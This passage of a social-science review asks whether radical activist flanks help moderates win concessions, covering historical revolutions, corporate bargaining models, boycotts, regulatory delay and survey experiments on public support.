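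Belgioioso and colleagues argue that the moderates were too weak to gain anything from the militants. But the government's refusal to share power probably helped make them weak, since a party that wins nothing has trouble keeping its supporters. Moderates' ability to restrain their supporters can therefore result from concessions as well as prompt them. Governments that wait for moderates to prove they can control their supporters may lose the moderates in the meantime.

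### Why moderates keep their distance

Belgioioso and colleagues assume a government will find a well-organised movement reassuring. In *Shared Terrains*, a master's thesis at the Mexican research centre CIDE, Macías Medellín (2020) objects that an organisation strong enough to control its followers could also use them to start a civil war after winning concessions. So rulers need some reason to think the moderates will stay moderate.

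He describes the decision with two quantities. One is the harm rulers suffer by refusing, including economic damage and lost support among the public, soldiers and politicians. The other is how much assurance they have that, if they concede, their opponents will spare their lives, leave them some place in politics and stop anyone from wrecking the deal. Rulers are more willing to concede as the sum of the two rises. Suppose the harm from refusing is 40, but they put the danger of trusting the opposition at 50. Conceding would leave them 10 worse off than refusing, so they refuse. If the moderates can reduce that danger to 20, conceding would leave them 20 better off.

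In Macías Medellín's account, moderates reduce the danger by refusing to coordinate with the radicals, so that they can plausibly deny any connection. People who are tired of both the violence and the government can then support the moderates, which gives the rulers more to lose by refusing concessions. The moderates also become safer to deal with, because they depend on followers who would leave if they turned violent.

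His main example is the campaign against the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet from 1983 to 1989. Moderates organised strikes and protests while an armed group, the Manuel Rodríguez Patriotic Front, attacked government and military targets. The regime made concessions to the moderate middle classes by offering them debt relief, letting exiles return, tolerating critical media and allowing some political activity. It did not negotiate with the armed group.

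This creates a dilemma for moderates, because offering to call off the violence makes them sound connected to the people committing it, but without a connection they can't promise that it will stop. They can partly escape this by promising only to keep their own supporters from joining the radicals. Macías Medellín thinks the state can deal with the radicals itself, because once the public has rallied to the moderates, it will accept harsher treatment of the radicals. So in his account, a settlement can include both a reward for the moderates and repression of the radicals.

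He tested the idea on campaigns between 1955 and 2013 that sought regime change, secession, autonomy or an end to occupation. He compared mainly violent campaigns with three other types: purely nonviolent campaigns, mixed campaigns in which moderates openly tolerated the radicals, and mixed campaigns in which they didn't. He counted a campaign as successful in a given year if the government made at least a limited concession, which could be just a conciliatory statement.

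| Campaign | Campaign-years | Odds of a concession, compared with a violent campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 99 | 4.3 times as high |
| Mixed, moderates keep their distance | 190 | 3.4 times as high |
| Mixed, moderates tolerate the radicals | 60 | 1.3 times as high (not clearly different) |

Moderates who kept their distance from radicals did much better than violent movements, but no better than movements with no violence at all. If radicals helped moderates by frightening the government, we would expect these moderates to have done better than the entirely nonviolent movements. Macías Medellín takes the result as evidence that violence can help, because the mixed campaigns did so much better than the violent ones. But it fits at least as well with the explanation that the moderates won their concessions themselves and the radicals added nothing. His comparison of the two sorts of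 mixed campaign is also uncertain, because moderates tolerated radicals in only a few campaigns.

He also couldn't link most of the attacks to particular campaigns, so he counted political violence anywhere in the country that year. A peaceful campaign could therefore count as mixed because of attacks by people with a different cause. He acknowledges that he can't tell whether the concessions went to moderates, radicals or both.

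His figures for central leadership also conflict with those of Belgioioso and colleagues. In all six of his models of mixed campaigns, centrally led campaigns were less likely to win concessions, though only one result was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The two studies define violence and success differently, so one doesn't refute the other. But if central leadership had as large an effect as the earlier estimates imply, we would expect some sign of it in such similar data.

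### Fear from abroad

Violence at home is a flawed measure of a government's fear because the violence may result from the government's weakness. Aidt and Jensen avoided this problem by looking at revolutions in other countries. A king learns something about his own prospects when a neighboring government falls, even if his own subjects have not yet done anything.

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, adapted the Acemoglu–Robinson model so that nobody knows whether a revolution at home would succeed. Both rulers and ruled take a successful revolution in a similar country as a sign that conditions are favourable. The people become more willing to revolt, and the elite has to act before they do. It extends the vote if repression would cost it more than democracy would. For example, if democracy would cost the elite 3 units in every period, and it values next period's income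 at nine-tenths of this period's, the total loss is worth 30 today. It would then extend the vote if repression cost more than 30 and repress if it cost less. In this model, the same news from abroad can therefore lead to reform in one country and repression in another.

Aidt and Jensen listed revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and based their main measure on 16 major ones. For each country, they counted only the events elsewhere. They compared this count with the share of men who could vote in 12 Western European countries, and with the timing of reforms in a larger group. In some versions, they gave more weight to revolutions in countries that were nearer or had a more similar language.

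One extra revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of about 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a suffrage reform. The rise is small in any one year, but it accumulates because countries that extended the vote usually kept it extended. Aidt and Jensen estimate the eventual effect at around 30 percentage points.

The timing of past reforms fits the threat explanation. In the revolutionary waves of 1820, 1830 and 1848, the revolutions came before the reforms in every affected country except Switzerland. Denmark is the clearest case. In March 1848, while revolution was spreading across central Europe, the Danish king promised a broader franchise to a crowd outside his palace before any revolution in Copenhagen. Denmark got a new constitution the next year.

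Aidt and Jensen considered several other explanations. Revolutions and reforms might both have followed from the spread of liberal ideas, so they counted the liberal writers living in or exiled from each country. Adjusting for this count made little difference to the result. They also calculated that unmeasured differences between countries would need to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to account for the whole effect.

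Governments might also have been copying each other's reforms. Aidt and Jensen found no sign of this in the share of men who could vote. But in their analysis of the timing of reforms, reforms abroad mattered, and the estimated effect of revolutions shrank, though it remained positive. In their model, rulers may copy out of fear, because they can infer from a neighbour's reform that the neighbour has seen danger.

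Aidt and Jensen's method has an unavoidable weakness. Revolutions come in waves, so anything else that happened across Europe in 1848 or 1918 could look like an effect of revolution. When they allowed for shocks common to all countries in each year, the estimate was slightly smaller and less certain. The end of the First World War is especially hard to interpret, since governments had reasons to reward the men they had sent to fight as well as reasons to fear them.

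The reforms of 1917 to 1919 went beyond voting. Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) argue in *Reforming to Survive* that the Bolshevik revolution led governments elsewhere to shorten working hours and expand social benefits. In *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, a post on the Broadstreet blog, they explain that the Russian communists gave foreign revolutionaries an example to follow and promised them help. Much of this help was to come through the Comintern, the international organisation of communist parties founded in 1919.

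Rasmussen and Knutsen used a country's representation at the Comintern's 1919 meeting as a sign that its elites faced a credible threat. Countries where the threat was greater expanded their social policies more, and some of the differences lasted for decades. This gives some support to Acemoglu and Robinson's remark that governments find social security hard to cut. Workers apparently won policies that outlasted the threat without controlling the state.

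However, a country that sent delegates to Moscow probably had a strong labour movement, which can win shorter hours by striking or by voting. The international comparison can't fully separate the effects of strikes and votes from the effect of elites' fear of revolution. Rasmussen and Knutsen therefore also used Norwegian archives to trace how elites' view of the danger changed alongside the concessions they made. This evidence is valuable because it concerns what the people in power believed.

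None of this work shows whether moderates benefited at the radicals' expense. Aidt and Jensen measure how many men could vote, and Rasmussen and Knutsen measure benefits for urban workers, which moderate and radical workers received alike. In Norway, the main Labour Party joined the Comintern, so the radicals weren't a fringe. Aidt and Jensen mention one way that a concession could divide a movement. In the nineteenth century, the likely leaders of a revolution were often middle-class liberals, so a small extension of the vote to people like them could deprive the revolution of its leaders, but they don't test this statistically.

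Some historians doubt that fear had much to do with these concessions. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, quote the economist Roger Congleton, who points out that governments between 1830 and 1930 passed their liberal reforms through existing constitutional procedures. He adds that no country had a large revolt before every reform, and that many large demonstrations led to nothing. The first point isn't decisive, because a frightened parliament can follow its own rules. We would also expect some reforms without revolts if elites acted early enough. But a theory that counts both revolts and their absence as support risks explaining any outcome, so it helps to have a measure of fear that doesn't depend on revolts at home.

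Aidt and Gabriel Leon used a different measure, riots, for sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007. Riots and democratic reform may have common causes, so Aidt and Leon looked at riots that followed droughts, which no government or protester controls. In Aidt and colleagues' summary, riots caused by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. Drought could also weaken governments in other ways, such as by reducing tax revenue, which may explain some of the effect. Still, these riots seem to have pushed governments toward reform, whereas riots didn't help the peaceful campaigns in Belgioioso and colleagues' data. Rulers may see a riot as a sign that the whole population is close to revolt without finding the moderates in a particular movement any more useful.

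### Britain's riots and its reformers

Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832 comes closer to a concession to moderates. It favoured the middle classes over the workers, who had caused much of the disorder. We would expect roughly this result if a violent group had frightened the elite into rewarding a more respectable one.

*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) studies the Swing riots, in which farm labourers protested against low wages and destroyed threshing machines between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. It compares the number of riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies with the share of seats that pro-reform politicians won there in 1831. Only 344,000 people could vote, and they were much better off than the rioters, so their votes give some idea of how the privileged reacted to violence nearby.

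Areas with more riots might have differed from others in ways that also made them favour reform. To account for this, Aidt and Franck used the road network. Riots spread from village to village along the roads, so some constituencies were more exposed because of where the roads ran. From this they estimated that the two parties favouring reform wouldn't have won their majority without the riots, and Aidt and colleagues think the reform would then probably have failed. But roads also carried newspapers, travellers and political argument, so the estimate may include some of their influence as well as that of the riots.

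The reformers were moderates in the sense that they offered a limited change through Parliament, and they gained seats after farm labourers rioted. But the labourers weren't the radical flank of the reform movement. They rioted mainly over pay and machines, not the vote, and the act did nothing about pay or machines. We also can't tell whether voters near the riots feared a revolution or had simply concluded, without fearing for their own property, that the old Parliament was governing badly.

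Members of Parliament (MPs) behaved differently when the House of Commons voted on the reform bill on 22 March 1831, before the election. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important role in how MPs voted. Violent unrest had some influence in urban areas and none in rural ones, where the Swing riots had taken place. Some MPs also voted out of self-interest, particularly those from counties that would gain seats.

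The rural riots seem to have influenced voters but not the politicians already in Parliament. Peaceful pressure mattered more to those politicians, and it could work without any prospect of violence. A large public meeting can show an MP that reform is popular and that opposing it may cost him his seat, which is itself a credible threat. But it may also persuade him that the reformers are right, and his voting record doesn't show whether he was threatened or persuaded.

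### When unrest brings less

In Russia, districts where peasants had rebelled more often received less peasant representation, the opposite of what we would expect if fear made governments generous. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2018) studied the councils that the tsar's government created in the 1860s to run local affairs, as part of the Great Reforms that also freed the serfs. The government gave peasants some seats, but their share varied from district to district. The paper compared that share with how often peasants had rebelled in each district in the previous decade.

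The historical records of unrest are patchy, and some causes of unrest may also have affected how the government allocated seats. The study therefore relied partly on differences in unrest that came from the earlier history of serfdom and from religious divisions, and the relationship between unrest and seats remained.

Russian peasants who rebelled often fit Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which people who can revolt often enough will accept payments instead of the vote. The government could therefore have kept them quiet without sharing power.

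If so, we should see the government or the councils paying these peasants in some other way. Castañeda Dower and colleagues report that the later evidence on redistribution doesn't fit this part of the model. The elite seems to have withheld seats from rebellious peasants, but not for the reason Acemoglu and Robinson give. Officials and landowners may simply not have wanted to give power to people they expected to use it against them. In the decision rule, rebellious peasants would raise both the chance of escalation and the cost of conceding, and the cost may have grown faster.

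Aidt and Jensen's results need not conflict with this. A revolution in a neighbouring country is sudden and may pass quickly, whereas Russian officials had a decade of experience with the districts. A shock may frighten a government into changing the rules, while officials who are used to unrest may learn from it whom to keep out. If the same holds for organised movements, radicals who are always disruptive may help their moderates less than radicals who have only recently become disruptive.

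A concession can also fail to bring calm. *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen, 2015) studies peasant disturbances around Russia's emancipation of the serfs in 1861. Officials had hoped the reform would prevent rebellion, but disturbances among the former serfs increased after it. They were most pronounced in provinces where village communes made it easier to act together and where fertile soil gave people more to fight over. Many peasants were disappointed with the terms, and they had also come to expect more. A government that cared only about keeping the peace would have been better off without a reform that had this result, even if the reform had no other drawbacks.

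## Do companies concede to avoid pressure from radicals?

Few companies have to worry about revolution, but they do worry about lost sales, delays, unease among staff and investors, and new regulation. These dangers are smaller than the ones that frightened European kings, though activists also usually ask companies for less, such as buying paper from a different supplier. Because both the threat and the concession are smaller, we can't infer from governments' behaviour how companies will respond.

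Outsiders also have fewer official ways to influence a company. In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), the sociologist Brayden King points out that a few senior managers make a company's decisions and that people who don't own shares have little access to those managers. Activists therefore often try to damage the company's profits or reputation instead.

Unlike most governments, companies have competitors, so activists can target one company and spare another. Managers may therefore concede so that a campaign targets a competitor instead. They can also choose which activists to deal with. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) describes a survey in which businesses rated environmental groups by influence and credibility. The Environmental Defense Fund, the Nature Conservancy and the World Wildlife Fund were classed as trusted partners. The Rainforest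 Action Network, which runs aggressive campaigns against companies, was classed as "The Uninvited", although its credibility rating was about average.

### Bidding for protection

Baron and colleagues built a model with two companies, a moderate group and a radical group, which they call cooperative and confrontational. Both groups want the companies to make the same kind of change, such as protecting users' privacy, and the change costs the companies money. The game goes as follows:

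1. The radical group prepares a campaign that would cost its target h.
2. Each company offers the moderate group a change that would cost the company x.
3. The moderate group chooses one company, which makes the change and receives an endorsement worth r.
4. The radical group campaigns against the other company, which gives in and makes a change that costs it h.

The chosen company gains r − x and the other loses h, so a company would rather be chosen if x is less than r + h.

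Suppose the endorsement is worth $20 to each company and the campaign would cost its target $30. If one company offers the moderates $40, the other can offer $41 and lose $21 overall instead of losing $30 to the campaign. Neither will offer more than $50, because at that price a company loses as much by winning the endorsement as by facing the campaign. So the moderates get $50. Without the radicals, the companies would offer at most $20, the value of the endorsement. Each extra dollar of threatened harm raises the amount the moderates can get by a dollar.

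If the companies don't know which of them the moderates prefer, they bid less, because the higher offer might not win. In that case, a one-dollar increase in the threat to only one company raises its offer by 67 cents and its competitor's by 33 cents, because the competitor is bidding against a company with more to lose.

The model makes the strong assumptions that the radicals always campaign against the company the moderates reject and always leave the other one alone. In the decision rule, this would mean that a company faces a certain loss if it offers nothing (p0 = 1) and no risk once the moderates have chosen it (p1 = 0). The model therefore builds in both a credible threat and perfect restraining power.

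### Playing the game for money

Baron and colleagues then ran an online experiment with people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They dropped the 28 per cent of participants who failed a comprehension check or gave inconsistent answers, leaving 837 usable responses. Each participant played the moderate group, the radical group or one of two advertising companies, and earned between $1.00 and $1.50 for 6 to 12 minutes. One company already had a basic privacy policy, which had cost it $10, and the other had none. Baron and colleagues combined the participants' choices afterwards by drawing players at random, rather than having them play each other live.

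The radical group started with $10 to spend on its campaign, and the moderate group could give it another $10 or $20.

| Moderates' contribution | Harm from the radicals' campaign | Offer the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30 | $50 |
| $10 | $45 | $65 |
| $20 | $52 | $72 |

The players who ran companies offered more as the threatened harm rose, though their offers averaged $8 to $14 below the model's predictions. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the players saw the three threats in ascending order, with a table of what each offer would earn them. Baron and colleagues also dropped anyone who lowered an offer when the threat increased, so the average offer could have stayed flat but couldn't have fallen.

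More surprisingly, many moderates helped pay for the radicals' campaign. Of the 161 people who played the moderate group, half gave the radicals $10 and another 17 per cent gave $20. Giving the first $10 benefits a moderate who cares only about her own deal, because it raises the companies' offers by $15. The second $10 raises them by only $7, so giving it makes sense only if she also values what the radicals win from their target. Players who said they cared about both groups' achievements gave $11.20 on average, compared with $4.70 from those who said they cared only about their own group's.

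Baron and colleagues describe this as donors shifting money from the moderates to the radicals, but these donors were members of the public playing a game. The instructions also encouraged this shift. They explained that companies would find the moderate group more attractive if the radicals could do more harm, and told players, "You are willing to contribute funds". Baron and colleagues say that they ran the experiment to measure how people behave in the game, and that it doesn't test the theory.

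Some funders give to both radical and moderate groups. In 2013 the Tides Foundation, which collects donations and distributes them to activist groups, gave $97,000 to the Rainforest Action Network, more than $100,000 to the Environmental Defense Fund and $451,700 to the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation. We can't tell from these grants whether Tides wanted the radicals to improve the moderates' bargaining position. It may just have liked all three groups.

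### Partners who can't stop the protests

Outside the experiment, working with moderates gives companies only partial protection. Wal-Mart began working with the Environmental Defense Fund in 2005, which may have led some environmental campaigners to back off, but union-backed activists kept targeting the company for its opposition to unions. The office supplies chain Staples agreed to let Greenpeace help monitor a paper supplier accused of deforestation, but the Rainforest Action Network still protested at Staples stores.

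McDonald's worked with the animal rights group PETA for nine years, until 2009. In 2004, during that truce, the Animal Rights Militia damaged two of the company's outlets in California. Baron and colleagues argue that the militants' existence made PETA a more attractive partner. But if PETA couldn't restrain them, McDonald's couldn't avoid their attacks by conceding to PETA. A simpler reason to keep PETA happy was that PETA itself could turn on the company. It did so when talks over slaughter methods broke down, launching a "McCruelty" campaign against the company's image.

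### What a boycott costs

Baron and colleagues chose the size of the threat in their game, but real companies have to estimate it. Brayden King's work on boycotts suggests that the threat is often small. He studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. He measured damage to a company's finances by falls in its share price, since investors sell when they expect lower profits, and damage to its image by how often the national media covered the boycott.

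Activists had much more influence over a boycott's media coverage than over the company's share price. Public demonstrations, celebrity endorsements and backing from a formal organisation all brought a boycott more coverage, but none of them affected the share price. The initial fall in share price depended mainly on the company. Large companies were more vulnerable, while companies with money to spare were better able to avoid a fall. In Luders's framework, spare money lowers a company's disruption costs, so it can afford to resist.

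King found that continuing media attention led to further falls in the share price, so a protest that investors ignore on the first day may still hurt the company financially if journalists keep writing about it. Most protests probably don't stay in the news that long. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, King has suggested that because activists now target so many companies, a company might do better to "wait it out".

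Earlier studies that King cites estimate that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. That is a respectable rate for people with no formal power over a company, but most of these boycotts may still win nothing. Boycotts that never became prominent probably did worse. Companies can also respond without giving in. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television shows it considered immoral, the company paid for newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television".

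According to the Kellogg School of Management, King thinks boycotts worked during the civil rights movement because they directly hurt businesses' profits, whereas companies today depend more on their image. In an earlier study, he found that media coverage made concessions more likely, especially when the company's reputation had recently declined. Activists may get more from a company whose reputation is slipping than from one that has behaved worse but is widely admired.

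Pressure from people with a stake in the company may also worry managers more than pressure from outsiders. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* reports King's finding that shareholder activism affected a company's long-term financial performance more than boycotts did. Financial analysts apparently assume that shareholders know things about the company that outsiders don't.

The boycott studies show that companies respond to costs, which the threat explanation requires, but they don't show that radicals help moderates, because the group that calls a boycott is often the one that wins the concession. In 2001 the Rainbow Coalition, the civil rights organisation led by Jesse Jackson, boycotted Toyota over an advertisement it considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced that it would increase its spending with minority businesses by 35 per cent. In King's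 account, no separate moderate group was involved.

### Delay on American rivers

Activists can also put pressure on a company through its regulator. Grandy and Hiatt (2023), in *The Radical Flank Revisited*, studied 778 applications for licences to run US hydroelectric plants between 1987 and 2019. Environmental and fishing groups opposed many of these plants because dams and turbines can kill fish and damage rivers. A federal agency issues the licences, but a state can delay or block one by refusing to certify that the plant meets the state's water quality standards.

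The study classified activists by tactics, counting formal objections to an application as moderate and protests reported in newspapers as radical. Grandy and Hiatt treated an application as facing protest if a protest about the same waterway had taken place in the previous three years. They then examined what happened when an application faced both tactics, as 12 per cent did at some point.

Across all the states, the combination was associated with a 33 per cent longer wait for a licence, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. Grandy and Hiatt expected the effect to depend on state regulators' discretion, or freedom to interpret the law. They measured discretion by counting and weighting state laws that stop regulators from restricting how owners use their property. More of these laws meant less discretion.

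| Regulators' discretion | Applications | Change in waiting time with both tactics | Rough 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 592 | 90 per cent longer | 25 to 190 per cent longer |
| Low | 187 | 33 per cent shorter | 4 to 53 per cent shorter |

The average wait was 1,695 days, so the estimates amount to about four extra years where regulators had high discretion and a year and a half less where they had low discretion. A company has to finance a plant before it can sell any electricity, so protesters who add four years to the wait may hurt it more than a boycott would, even if it loses no customers.

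Grandy and Hiatt attribute the difference to who takes the blame. When regulators have discretion, protesters can accuse them of failing the public, so the regulators try to end the embarrassment by satisfying the moderates. When the law leaves regulators little choice, they can blame the legislators who wrote it, and those legislators can use the protests to dismiss the whole movement as extreme. Consistent with this explanation, formal objections without protests slowed licensing in low-discretion states, so protests seem to have weakened a tactic that was already working.

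The difference between the two groups of states is hard to attribute to protesters choosing the most harmful projects. Those projects would take longer to license anyway, but protests were associated with faster licensing in low-discretion states. Grandy and Hiatt got similar results when they measured discretion by the number of state agencies involved in licensing, and when they adjusted for lasting differences between states.

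The low-discretion result is the weaker one. Protests and objections coincided in only 1.8 per cent of the study's observations. If such overlaps were equally common in both groups of states, the low-discretion estimate rests on about 20 observations.

The study also can't tell whether regulators gave way to moderates because they worried about their reputations or because the objectors seemed reasonable beside the protesters. Regulators would need enough discretion to act in either case. The study measures how long licences took but not the conditions attached to them. The moderates gained time, and perhaps plants that were safer for fish, but companies eventually got 88 per cent of the licences they applied for, and only 5 per cent of applications were withdrawn or rejected.

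Companies also seem to favour moderates when both moderates and radicals press them. Grandy and Hiatt cite an earlier study of climate activism against oil and gas companies, in which protests combined with congressional hearings made companies less likely to concede to radicals and more likely to respond to moderates.

### Conceding before there is a law

Grandy and Hiatt found in exploratory analyses that when hydropower companies addressed the concerns of regulators and moderates in advance, the movement was less able to delay their licences. Companies can also make preemptive concessions on a larger scale, by regulating themselves when they fear that a legislature will do it.

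Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain how companies can discourage people from campaigning for a law by voluntarily providing part of what it would give them. Campaigning takes time and money, and the concession leaves people with less to gain from it.

Companies can prevent a law by voluntarily doing less than it would require. Suppose a strict pollution law would be worth 50 to its supporters, and winning it would cost them 20. If the companies voluntarily make a cut worth 31, about three-fifths of the law's value, the law would add only 19, which is less than the campaign would cost.

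In this example, the campaigners do slightly better than if they had fought, since they gain 31 without spending anything. People who would have benefited from the law without campaigning for it do worse, getting 31 instead of 50.

The size of the concession also depends on how well organised the campaigners are, because better organisation lowers the cost of campaigning. If campaigning cost them 40, the companies could satisfy them with a cut worth just over 10, but if it cost 5, the companies would have to offer more than 45. A well-organised movement can therefore win large voluntary concessions without getting a law passed.

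Maxwell and colleagues tested whether companies cut releases of toxic chemicals to head off regulation. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation had become more likely, and found that companies cut their releases in response. But membership is an imperfect measure of this threat. Members are also customers, local voters and employees of the companies that pollute, so managers may have been responding to them in those roles as well as to the prospect of a law. The members are also mostly moderates, so the study is evidence that companies make preemptive concessions but not that radicals help to produce them.

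Voluntary measures seem to reduce demand for laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

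Companies have a reason to act together, because one company that refuses to join can sustain the demand for a law. But each would prefer that the others make the concessions that protect the industry's reputation. Baron and colleagues describe several industries that have overcome this problem. After the Rainforest Action Network targeted Citigroup for financing projects that threatened ecosystems and indigenous peoples, the bank and three others set up the Equator Principles, standards for the projects that banks finance. A decade later, 80 banks in 34 countries had adopted them. American timber companies created their own sustainability standard under pressure from supporters of the stricter Forest Stewardship Council. The voluntary commitments of AI companies could serve the same purpose, if voters and officials accept them in place of a law.

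Radicals may also go easier on a company that adopts a modest policy. In Baron and colleagues' experiment, some of the people playing the radical group could spend different amounts against each company. They spent about $12 on campaigns against the company with the basic privacy policy and about $21 against the one without. The weaker campaigns did roughly $8 to $12 less damage, about what the policy had cost. People playing the moderate group chose the company with the policy 69 per cent of the time, even though both companies' offers came from the same random range.

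Radicals could make self-regulation stricter by holding out for more than the moderates would accept. While the radicals keep campaigning, a law remains possible, so the companies have a reason to strengthen their voluntary standard until it satisfies the radicals too.

Timing also favours companies. Campaigners have to organise before they can win a law, and once they go home, they must repeat much of that work to restart the campaign. A company that wants to weaken its voluntary standard can wait until then. In the example, if the companies let the cut shrink from 31 to 25, a law would be worth another 25 to the campaigners, who would have to spend 20 to get it, so they would probably return. But if they had to spend 30 to revive the campaign, the companies could let the cut shrink almost to 20 before the campaigners had reason to return.

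## Can radicals help moderates without threatening anyone?

Companies and governments often give way to avoid a loss, but radicals may also help moderates without threatening anyone. If the contrast effect makes moderates look more reasonable, people may identify with them, that is, see moderates as similar to themselves. Radicals can also get an issue into the news, and moderates may be able to use the attention. If either of these leads to concessions, moderates don't need radicals who pose a credible threat.

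Fear is a poor explanation for NOW's growth after the 1970 strike, and it may not explain the donations in Haines's funding study either. Psychologists have since tested contrast more directly by having people read about radicals who can't hurt them.

### Tactics or demands?

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments, one about animal rights with 1,116 participants and one about climate change with 1,656. Everyone read about two groups in the same movement. The description of the moderate group was always the same, but the other group's demands and tactics were each either moderate or radical, depending on the participant.

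In the climate experiment, the moderate group lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and held peaceful demonstrations. The other group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

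Radical tactics made the radicals less popular and the moderates more popular. Average support for the moderate climate group was 73.2 out of 100 among people who had read about radical tactics and 69.3 among the others. In the animal rights experiment, the averages were 5.25 and 5.01 on a seven-point scale. Both gains are small, about 0.14 standard deviations, a unit that lets us compare different scales. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly about 54 per cent of the time.

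Radical demands made much less difference than radical tactics. In the climate experiment, support for the moderates averaged 68.4 when the other group was moderate in every way, 70.2 when only its demands were radical, and 73.5 when only its tactics were. The gap between 68.4 and 70.2 could easily be due to chance. AI pause protests combine a sweeping demand with mild tactics, and in both experiments this combination helped the moderates least.

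The participants weren't in any danger, so they can't have backed the moderates out of fear. But the radicals who helped the moderates were the ones who harmed someone else. Outside an experiment, a company whose property a group had damaged would see a threat while the public saw a contrast between radicals and moderates. So the experiments show that contrast can work without fear, but not that it works when the radicals are harmless.

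Simpson and colleagues think radical tactics made the moderates seem less extreme, so participants identified with them more and therefore supported them more. Consistent with this, people who had read about radical tactics rated the moderate climate group's tactics as less radical (14.9 out of 100, compared with 19.1) and identified with the group more. However, the researchers measured identification but didn't vary it, so some participants may have identified with the moderates because they already supported them.

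Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the design also favours contrast, because participants read about one group straight after the other. A newspaper reader who hears about the moderates a month after the radicals may remember only that climate activists throw stones. There was a hint of this guilt by association in the climate experiment. Radical tactics led participants to think that other people supported the moderates, and once Simpson and colleagues allowed for this, the remaining effect on support was negative.

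### Replications and failures

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, designed similar experiments before Simpson and colleagues had published theirs. They wrote fake newspaper articles about two protest groups, a main group and a flank. Either both were peaceful, both were violent, or only the flank was violent. To see whether a violent flank helped the moderates, they compared the version with only a violent flank to the wholly peaceful one, keeping the main group's description the same in both.

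Their first experiment had 485 British participants, who read about protests against a university's decision to offer less environmentally friendly food. The moderates gained a lot from the violent flank. Their average support was 4.12 out of 7 with it and 3.36 without it. The second experiment had 455 American participants, who read about a campaign to ban fracking. The moderates' gain was small enough to be due to chance (3.83 compared with 3.56). The radicals were less popular beside a peaceful group (1.91) than beside another violent one (2.70).

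Dasch and colleagues suggest that the backstory may explain the difference. The fracking article described the two groups as a single movement that had split over tactics, while the catering article mentioned no such history. The audiences may also have mattered. Nearly all the British participants sympathised with environmentalism, and in the American experiment only the more sympathetic participants gave the moderates clearly more support when there was a violent flank. If contrast works mainly on sympathisers, it may do little to persuade a hostile legislator or a company that would lose money.

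The large British result has not replicated so far. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no difference in support for the moderates. The study was small and self-published, and its participants were less conservative than the original ones. Plausible values for the effect in his sample range from about −0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which makes an effect as large as the original 0.50 unlikely but is compatible with the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found.

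A French experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 people is harder to dismiss. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, participants learned about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, while a control group learned about none of these. The extreme protests didn't increase support for a more moderate climate group. If the researchers divided people evenly among the five conditions, each had about 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.14 quite reliably. The extreme protests reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the more extreme the protest, the more support fell.

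Other researchers have found less damage to the wider cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. They found that blockades and graffiti could alienate people from the activists responsible, but found no evidence that these tactics reduced support for the climate movement as a whole.

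The moderates' own behaviour may partly explain why results vary so much. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, varied whether a moderate group endorsed another group or distanced itself from it. When the other group was radical, the moderates gained about half a standard deviation in support by distancing themselves and almost nothing by endorsing it. Distancing themselves from another moderate group didn't help them either.

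| Experiment | Participants in all | Moderates' gain in support from a radical flank (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, university food | 485 | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 455 | 0.16 (could be chance) |
| Kane, university food again | 127 | 0.03 (could be chance) |
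| *They’re going too far*, moderates keep their distance | 1,407 | 0.48 |
| *They’re going too far*, moderates endorse the radicals | same 1,407 | 0.07 (could be chance) |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 | no gain found |

The experiments suggest that contrast with radicals helps moderates, but usually only a little, and that moderates can lose this benefit by associating too closely with the radicals. This is in some tension with other advice to activists. Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics*, a University of Hamburg blog post that draws practical lessons from a study of protest, suggests that radical and moderate groups may both benefit from emphasising shared messages. Moderates could perhaps do this and still keep the contrast by repeating the radicals' grievance while rejecting their tactics.

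### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

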